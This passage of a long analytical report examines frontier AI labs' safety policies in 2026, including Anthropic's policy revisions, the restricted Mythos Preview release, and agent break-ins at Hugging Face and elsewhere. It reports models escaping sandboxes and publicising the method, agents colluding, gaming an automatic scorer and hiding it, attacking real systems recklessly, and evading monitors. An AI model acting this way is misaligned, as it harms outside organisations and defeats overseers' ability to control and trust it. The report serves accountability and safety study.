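One reason was that the thresholds proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. The US government had also become more interested in competition than in safety, and Anthropic thought the protections it had planned for later levels might be impossible without collective action.

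To illustrate the last point, Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which considers its own SL5 security standard "currently not possible". But version 3.0 recommends security roughly at SL4, the level below, even for the most dangerous models it describes. The example therefore does not show that Anthropic could not reach SL4 alone, though Anthropic may be right about that.

Anthropic also said that it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. It instead announced that it was withdrawing the promise, which counts in its favour. A drifting organization usually keeps the rule and gradually changes what it means, as the O-ring reviewers did.

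### Defenders and critics

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued in Shakeel Hashim's Transformer article *The end of voluntary pauses* that if the company stopped training while others went ahead, it would lose its credibility on risk and the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. He had hoped the original commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, but neither had followed.

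Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea of responsible scaling policies, thought the old commitments created pressure to underplay models' abilities in internal risk assessments without making anyone much safer, according to Transformer. He also thought people achieve more with a demanding but realistic goal than with one they cannot reach.

Karnofsky's first argument is the best one for the change. If assessors under a strict rule are tempted to find a model safe, the rule can itself cause the kind of drift that Vaughan described, and a company that removes it may get more honest assessments. But the argument also casts doubt on assessments from before the change. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, while admitting that this was becoming hard to rule out. Anthropic then removed that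 threshold from the policy just as its models were approaching it, although its Risk Reports must cover the danger of sabotage by models on which the company relies heavily.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, cautiously supported the defenders' view. It concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow in practice. Whether the update does more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies reacted.

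Hashim accepted that the reasoning was sound on its own terms, since withholding one model achieves little if a rival releases an equally dangerous one. But he objected to Anthropic giving up the principle that a developer should not build what it cannot confidently make safe. He thought Anthropic was playing word games when it wrote that it "cannot" commit alone, and that "will not" would be more accurate. He is right that Anthropic could make the promise, because it did so in 2023. Anthropic might have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping it. The disagreement is over whether that would be worse for the world, which nobody can settle by reading the policy.

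### Four revisions by July

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the changes since February, which went in both directions:

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; confirmed that Anthropic may pause when it chooses | Slightly looser on the threshold; no new duty to pause |
| 3.2, 29 April | Gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust powers over outside review | Tighter |
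| 3.3, 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed, probably looser overall |
| 3.4, 8 July | Narrowed the research threshold and staff access to full Risk Reports; required Anthropic to disclose redactions | Mostly looser |

The clearest tightening was in April. The Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report even when the policy would not otherwise require one, so someone other than the company's managers can start a review. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whereas Anthropic previously only had to consult it about who they would be, and it receives regular briefings. But the board still decides on changes to the policy and only has to consult the Trust.

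The revised weapons threshold is harder to classify because Anthropic lowered the harm required but raised the ability required of the model. In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help a group, such as a moderately resourced team with expert support, to make and use weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. From May, the model had to be able to replace the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit, throughout the process from designing the weapon to releasing it. The weapon only had to be about as destructive as COVID-19. A model that helped such a team significantly without replacing the specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic said the revision better tracked the threat it was concerned about.

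The research threshold became harder to meet twice. In April Anthropic clarified that AI would have to double the rate of progress, not just researchers' productivity. Progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. If more computing power and better methods normally give a ninefold increase in a year, the threshold would require about an 81-fold increase. In July Anthropic added that a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI. By then the policy also had a second test, which a model would meet if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost.

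These definitions matter because the same threshold determines which models are "highly capable". Anthropic's duty to delay and its basic duty to get an outside review begin only at that threshold, so making it harder to cross also postponed both duties.

Also in July, Anthropic narrowed access to the full Risk Report. It must now share the report with at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could see it. Anthropic said this was because some information is very sensitive and the company is growing. The remaining staff still get a lightly redacted version. But the policy relies on employees to object if the public version leaves out too much, so having fewer readers of the full report weakens that check. Anthropic also no longer commits to having separate internal reviewers criticize each report, only to seeking internal feedback.

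### The case for systematic erosion

Hashim criticized one company over one promise. The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerns OpenAI, and Greenblatt's objection to the insider exclusion of May 2025 concerns Anthropic's security. Together, these criticisms support the stronger claim that the whole system of voluntary standards is breaking down under commercial pressure, a claim none of these critics made in those cases.

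On this view, the companies loosen a rule when it is about to constrain them, as with the insider exclusion and OpenAI's reading of its misalignment rule. Anthropic also removed its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher when it could barely rule out that its models had reached that threshold. Most of the changes look small. Anthropic called the insider change "minor" and the April 2026 revisions "mostly clarificatory", so readers of any single revision have little reason to compare the current policy with the original promise.

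The companies' rules also now depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI may relax its rules if a rival is careless, and Anthropic promises to wait only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are demonstrably careful. Anthropic warned that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Companies also borrow from each other's frameworks, as OpenAI did when it took some of its five criteria from Meta, so a looser rule can spread as easily as a stricter one.

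The most convincing part of the claim is that it also explains the tightenings. Anthropic wrote that it had been able to apply ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", and OpenAI expected its cybersecurity monitors to affect little traffic. The companies tightened standards where the burden was manageable, and loosened them where a rule might have stopped training, restricted their own engineers or required defences against a state. Rasmussen would expect this pattern from organizations under economic pressure, and it would make the new filters and reports weak evidence against drift.

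### What learning would look like

Companies also change rules for good reasons, and the first version of any safety policy is bound to contain mistakes. But a change counts as learning only if experience showed that the old rule was faulty. Anthropic's change to its thresholds meets this test, because it had tested several models and repeatedly got unclear answers. Its decision to drop the pause pledge does not. Anthropic gave no example of a pause that had done harm, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer stops while others continue without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". It abandoned the pledge because it predicted that this situation would arise. The prediction may be correct, but a company that would lose money by pausing also has an obvious reason to believe it.

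The new rule would also have to control the same danger at least as well. Risk Reports make it easier to see when Anthropic takes a risk, and the Trust can now have someone examine them, but neither prevents the risk the way a duty to pause would. OpenAI's changes would count as learning if the persuasion work outside the framework were as rigorous as the tests it replaced, and if the Research Categories eventually got thresholds. The framework promises research but sets no deadline for the thresholds.

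Finally, some revisions should be inconvenient for the company. The Trust's new powers are inconvenient, as is the expanded system for reporting breaches that Anthropic announced in March 2026. But none of the 2026 revisions restored a firm duty to stop.

The changes to the thresholds look partly like learning, while Anthropic's removal of the pause pledge looks like a deliberate change of strategy. The removal does not fit the usual picture of drift, because Anthropic announced it and gave its reasons. But it lowered the written standard, so it supports the simpler claim that standards fell. The smaller revisions fit drift better, though each has a reasonable explanation.

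### Rules and conduct

The companies' conduct was sometimes stricter than their written rules and sometimes looser. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, but three months later it designated ChatGPT agent as High without having to. Anthropic weakened its pause pledge in February 2026, but it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release that spring and postponed a training run in November. With GPT-5.3-Codex, however, critics could point to a written duty that OpenAI had not carried out.

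Defenders can cite Anthropic's restraint as support for Karnofsky's expectation that realistic commitments would produce better results. But careful managers would show the same restraint under any policy, and a written rule matters most when managers become less careful or face more pressure. Under version 2.2, an outsider who learned that Anthropic was training a model without adequate security could have pointed to the sentence it had broken. Under version 3.4, Anthropic could continue training and still comply by describing the risk in its next report, unless one of the two scenarios about competitors applied.

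## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from general release, April to June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, but withheld it from the public. It gave selected organizations access so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable tool. The rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February, did not require this restriction. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a model of about the same strength to the public, with filters on the most dangerous subjects.

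### Who got the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and its terms restricted all of them to cybersecurity work. It promised up to $100 million in free usage, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) sent to the model and $125 per million received.

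Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, but it wanted to release models of similar strength once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous Opus model. Anthropic announced in April what would end the restriction, but not how good the safeguards had to be or who would judge them.

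In the partners' version, Anthropic monitored for cyber misuse, such as requests for help with a computer worm, but did not block it, because blocks would have hindered the defenders too. It kept its filters against biological weapons on.

In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi called Claude Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had at first kept entirely from the public. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it did not know what effects the model would have, whereas Anthropic had a specific danger in mind.

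### Flaws that nobody had noticed

Anthropic withheld the model largely because it could find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's developers, and turn them into working attacks with little human help. In a few weeks it found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Developers had fixed these OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them.

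Anthropic also compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. It gave each model 50 kinds of crash in the Firefox browser and asked it to turn one into an attack that ran its own code. Mythos Preview succeeded far more often, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two and repeated the test, Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The test left out the browser's other layers of defence, so it does not show that Mythos Preview could take over an ordinary user's computer through Firefox.

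Withholding the model from general release did not address the risks inside Anthropic, where staff had used an early version since 24 February. Before allowing this, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking that the model was unlikely to damage its internal systems, which it had not done for any earlier model. In one test, an early version followed an instruction to break out of a secured computer, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was its best-behaved model but probably also carried the greatest risk from misbehaviour, because it was more capable and staff gave it more freedom.

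### The test in Britain

The best outside evidence of Mythos Preview's hacking ability comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to go from first reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

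The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no defenders who could react and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. However, it was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on computing, so the results probably understate what a well-funded attacker could do with it.

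In May the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed the industrial simulation before.

These results confirm that Anthropic's concern had a basis, but they do not settle whether it had to withhold the model. Opus 4.6 completed half of the 32 steps on average, and Anthropic sold it to the public without filters blocking cyberattack requests. Where to draw the line between 16 and 22 steps is a matter of judgement, and Anthropic drew it earlier than it had to.

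### Other reasons to hold a model back

Anthropic may also have withheld Mythos Preview because it was expensive to run, because the company lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone, or because calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising.

Mythos Preview was probably expensive to run. Anthropic set the partners' price at two and a half times what it charged in June for the models that followed. It released a model to the public only when it had a cheaper one, as the cost explanation predicts. But a high price doesn't prove a high cost, and a company with an expensive model can charge a lot for it and let customers decide, rather than withhold it.

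There is better evidence for a shortage of computing capacity. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the public model, in June, it expected very high demand and included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks. After that, subscribers would have to pay by usage until there was enough capacity. If Anthropic was short of capacity in June, it was quite possibly short in April too, with a model that seems to have needed more of it. But Anthropic could have limited subscription access and charged for usage in April, as it did in June. A shortage explains a small launch better than it explains restricting the model to cybersecurity work.

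Withholding the model drew attention, but independent tests are some evidence that this was not the main purpose, because they suggest the model was unusually capable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, which mostly measure how well a model can exploit known flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some earlier comparisons found little difference between the two models, but they used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both scored close to the maximum.

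Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. So the thousands of flaws in Anthropic's announcement are weaker evidence of a new danger than the model's ability to build attacks from them.

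Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, supported the restriction. Still, a real danger can also make good publicity, and no test of the model can show which mattered more to Anthropic's managers. Their later staffing decisions are more informative. In the month before they released Fable 5, they moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards. A company that was only waiting for cheaper computing, or enjoying the publicity, would have had less reason to do that.

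### Uninvited users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that, despite the restriction, a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to Fortune (2026), and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that the group had guessed the model's web address. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

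The group reportedly did not use the model for cybersecurity, so it seems to have done little harm. But a criminal gang might have got in the same way, and the partners' version had no filters to block requests for cyberattacks. Anthropic was monitoring for cyber misuse, so it would have had little chance of detecting a group that avoided the subject. It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the group before journalists asked.

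A restricted release depends on the security of every organization with access, and here there were more than 50, besides Anthropic's own vendors. Critics had raised a similar problem in 2025 about data-centre staff at other companies, who might be able to reach Claude's weights. As far as anyone knows, Mythos Preview's weights did not leak, and the few uninvited users were far fewer than the people who would have had access under a general release. Still, the episode suggests that the restriction works more by reducing the number of determined attackers with access than by keeping them all out.

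### The public version

On 9 June Anthropic launched two versions of one new model, which it described as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The difference lay in their safeguards:

| Model | Users | Requests about cyberattacks | Price per million tokens, in and out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing partners and more than 40 other organizations | Anthropic monitors but does not block | $25 and $125, after free credits |
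| Claude Fable 5, June | The public | The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead | $10 and $50 |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | Organizations that already had Mythos Preview | Anthropic lifts the cyber safeguards | $10 and $50 |

Classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and pass suspicious ones to Opus 4.8. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. For biology, they cover far more than the ASL-3 filters of 2025. Anthropic was no longer certain that those narrow filters were enough, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, including harmless ones. It also began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, even for business customers, to help detect attacks. It estimated that the classifiers would redirect requests in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

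Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. The AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release", and these results support that. But Anthropic had not announced a standard in April, so nobody could check its judgement against one.

### Eighteen days of export controls

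Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls 18 days later, on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the method had only led the model to identify some software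 flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the method more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks.

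By Anthropic's account, Fable 5's safeguards held where it mattered and the government overreacted. The administration's account implies that Anthropic gave the public in June the abilities it had considered too dangerous in April. Anthropic's account is more convincing because it is more detailed and names models on which others could repeat the comparison, but Anthropic is also defending its own product. Either way, the suspension does not count as restraint by Anthropic, because the government imposed it.

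### What the wait cost

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later claimed that the company lost much of a several-month lead by holding the model back from February to June. If so, Anthropic gave up more for this precaution than any developer had for an earlier one.

Fifteen weeks passed between 24 February, when Anthropic staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, and the launch of Fable 5. Only the nine weeks from 7 April clearly resulted from the decision to withhold the model, because Anthropic was still training and testing it for part of the fifteen weeks and would have needed some weeks to prepare a launch in any case. During those nine weeks, partners used Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's engineers and researchers continued to use it every day. Anthropic therefore gave up sales and customers but kept the model's help with its own research.

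The size of the lead is also uncertain. Epoch AI's seven-month figure is a lead over the trend in hacking ability, not over the nearest competitor in general ability. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the early version of Mythos Preview at hacking, and OpenAI launched it before Anthropic launched Fable 5, which suggests competitors closed part of the gap while Anthropic waited. Amodei argued in November that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. If that is true, nine weeks is a large share of any lead. But Amodei was using this argument to show that Anthropic's delays were a real sacrifice, so he had a reason to make the sacrifice look large.

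Three kinds of evidence could confirm his claim. A launch plan from before April would show when Anthropic would otherwise have released the model. Figures on the company's computing capacity that spring would show how much access it could have sold, since a shortage would make the loss smaller. Monthly comparisons of the April version with the best rival model then available, across many kinds of task, would show how quickly the lead shrank. Outsiders can make the comparisons, but only Anthropic has the plan and the capacity figures.

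### How much the restraint weighs

Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos Preview because of what it found in its own tests, before any disaster had occurred. Reason's model does not lead us to expect this from a drifting organization. Other developers would probably have equally capable models within months, so Anthropic used the time to give defenders a head start, which was sensible because it could only postpone the danger.

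No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision did not follow from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the four dangers from the policy that it assessed for the model did not include cyberattacks. Critics can fairly object that the company's main safety policy did not cover the most dangerous new ability of its most dangerous model. Defenders can answer that Anthropic was more careful than its policy required.

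Outsiders could check Anthropic's reason for the restriction unusually well, because the AI Security Institute and Epoch AI both examined the model's abilities. They could not check the restriction itself, and a few unauthorized people got around it. Even so, the restriction is better evidence against drift than the ASL-3 activation or OpenAI's High designations, because Anthropic withheld a finished product from general release. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had clearly had the capacity to sell the model to everyone, since a shortage could have made withholding it easier.

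The public restriction lasted nine weeks, but access to the unfiltered model is still restricted. On 6 October Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access, which include Claude Mythos 5.1. Security professionals can apply for these levels, so more people can use the strongest cyber abilities, but only with Anthropic's approval.

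## OpenAI and Anthropic pause training after their agents break into outside systems, July to September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI had not told these agents to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during misconfigured evaluations. Both companies paused some of their training. In Reason's model, even a drifting organization adds protection after an accident, so these pauses are weaker evidence against drift than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, which no accident had forced.

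### The break-ins

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model did most of the damage, and the agents ran without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. They obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and also got into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence against its own agents only on 20 July. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility a day later.

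This prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs that found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which ran the test environments. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to contact before publishing had not noticed the break-ins.

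In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

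### What the companies stopped

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for completing them. Models often use tools during this training, so a badly behaved one can do harm long before its release.

| Pause | Dates | What stopped | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tool use in research | From about 20 July, lifted case by case | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | A limited, more secure way to run code | Each project meets the new security controls |
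| OpenAI, models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and product work | Hardened research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | Until 28 August | One large reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs to study the models' behaviour | More evidence of alignment, and new safety and security requirements |
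| OpenAI, most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and internal use | Work on less capable models | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Anthropic, cyber evaluations | From 23 July; internal tests stopped briefly, external ones for several weeks | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Most model training | Real-time monitoring, and new rules for outside testers |
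| Anthropic, higher-risk training | Several weeks; some of it still paused on 31 August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk environments | A new monitor, or a review by hand |

In every case, the company that imposed the pause also judged whether it had met the condition for ending it.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that its unreleased model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI did not publish the exact dates of the two-week pause. If it began in July, as press reports suggest, the break-in was probably the main reason, because OpenAI did not conclude until 7 August that Astra might be Critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training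 runs and work on customer products continued during the pause.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems better and to extend its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Software now checks the models' reasoning and actions and alerts staff to the most serious signs of trouble. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activities.

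On 18 August OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that its models behave as intended, before it began its largest run. *Path to Astra* (2026), published two weeks later, reported that OpenAI had restarted the run on 28 August with the new requirements in place and was still holding back some smaller experiments. OpenAI did not publish a pass mark for the requirements, so outsiders could not tell how close the decision had been.

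In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that OpenAI counted 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, so the pause began around 20 September. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) presented the pause as following from that disclosure, although it had begun about five days earlier.

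During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had found and, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, barred internet access during frontier training. It then resumed training. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

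OpenAI restarted training in August after judging its new requirements good enough for its largest run. Within weeks, one model had escaped and a deliberate search had found other ways out, which casts doubt on the decision to restart. OpenAI may have been right that the August controls were much better than the July ones. But when a company writes a condition and also judges whether it has met it, the condition can be too easy to meet without anybody intending it.

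Anthropic paused less than OpenAI. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) said the company had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions only the higher-risk environments, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Before restarting external evaluations, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow new rules. Testers must work without internet access by default, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and watch its actions as they happen.

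The halt to evaluations is also only partly a tightening. It stopped Claude from breaking into anyone else's systems, but for several weeks it also kept outside specialists from testing Anthropic's unreleased models for dangerous hacking abilities.

### Where the two responses differ

In mid-August the companies seemed to disagree about whether a pause was needed. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". A few days earlier, Anthropic had argued that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet Anthropic had probably paused its higher-risk training environments by then, though it did not announce this until the end of the month. Its argument and its pause can be reconciled,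 because it paused certain environments and not a whole model, but anyone who relied on its mid-August statement would have thought that it was continuing as usual.

Anthropic also compared itself favourably with OpenAI at first. In July it said that it had found its own incidents, that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had escaped from a sealed environment, and that the failures were closer to operational mistakes than to misalignment. The first point is fair, since Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. But OpenAI traced the attack to its agents within about nine days, while Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August.

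In September Anthropic withdrew much of the third point. After more analysis, it concluded that Claude had been biased towards believing the real internet was a simulation and had pursued its tasks recklessly. It admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed. It was most worried about Mythos 5. When Anthropic replayed the episode with clearer signs that the targets were real, Mythos 5 kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a test modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time.

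That correction counts in Anthropic's favour, because few people outside the company could have contested the earlier explanation and the new one made its products look worse. Anthropic also reported that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

### What outside investigators found

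OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what its agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and reported on the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt is the Redwood researcher who had objected to Anthropic's insider exclusion in 2025.

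The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents already had a way to cheat and mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would accept their answers. This corrected the common story that the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. The investigators rarely saw agents try to deceive humans, although many tried to hide their cheating from the scorer.

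Nearly everything else in the public account comes from OpenAI. Greenblatt (2026) explained in his own summary that the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned fixes. The agreement covered 7 to 13 July, although agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. OpenAI also worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, but OpenAI itself reported what staff had noticed beforehand and whether the new monitors would have caught the attack.

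These facts matter most for the drift claim. METR wanted a fuller inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what that inquiry should cover, including which training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. METR thought the inquiry could take weeks or months.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's defences. They had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity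 linked to its agents, so Hugging Face was far from the only one affected.

Anthropic's agreement with METR was broader. It gave METR eight weeks, which the two could extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins and to employees who were free to share confidential information. But the findings Anthropic published in September were its own. The incident at the AI Security Institute is the only Claude case that an outside body reported first.

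### Earlier warnings

If the break-ins resulted from drift, there should be earlier signs of trouble that staff came to treat as normal. OpenAI had several. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 5 July, after the agents brought down an internal service, OpenAI opened a security incident. Its security team closed the weaknesses it knew of, and the hacking evaluations resumed. The leaders who handled that incident did not know about the unauthorized channel or understand what it meant. The attack on Hugging Face began within days.

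OpenAI also had monitors that covered many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

This resembles Challenger in one respect: Marshall's 1985 launch constraint never reached the senior managers who approved the launch, and the May warning at OpenAI never reached the people who decided in July that the tests could resume. But nothing public shows that OpenAI's leaders saw agents roaming the internet and judged it acceptable, as the O-ring reviewers did with burned rings. Also, only about six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack, whereas the O-ring damage recurred for more than four years. Failing to pass on bad news is a serious fault, but an organization can do so without having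 lowered its standards.

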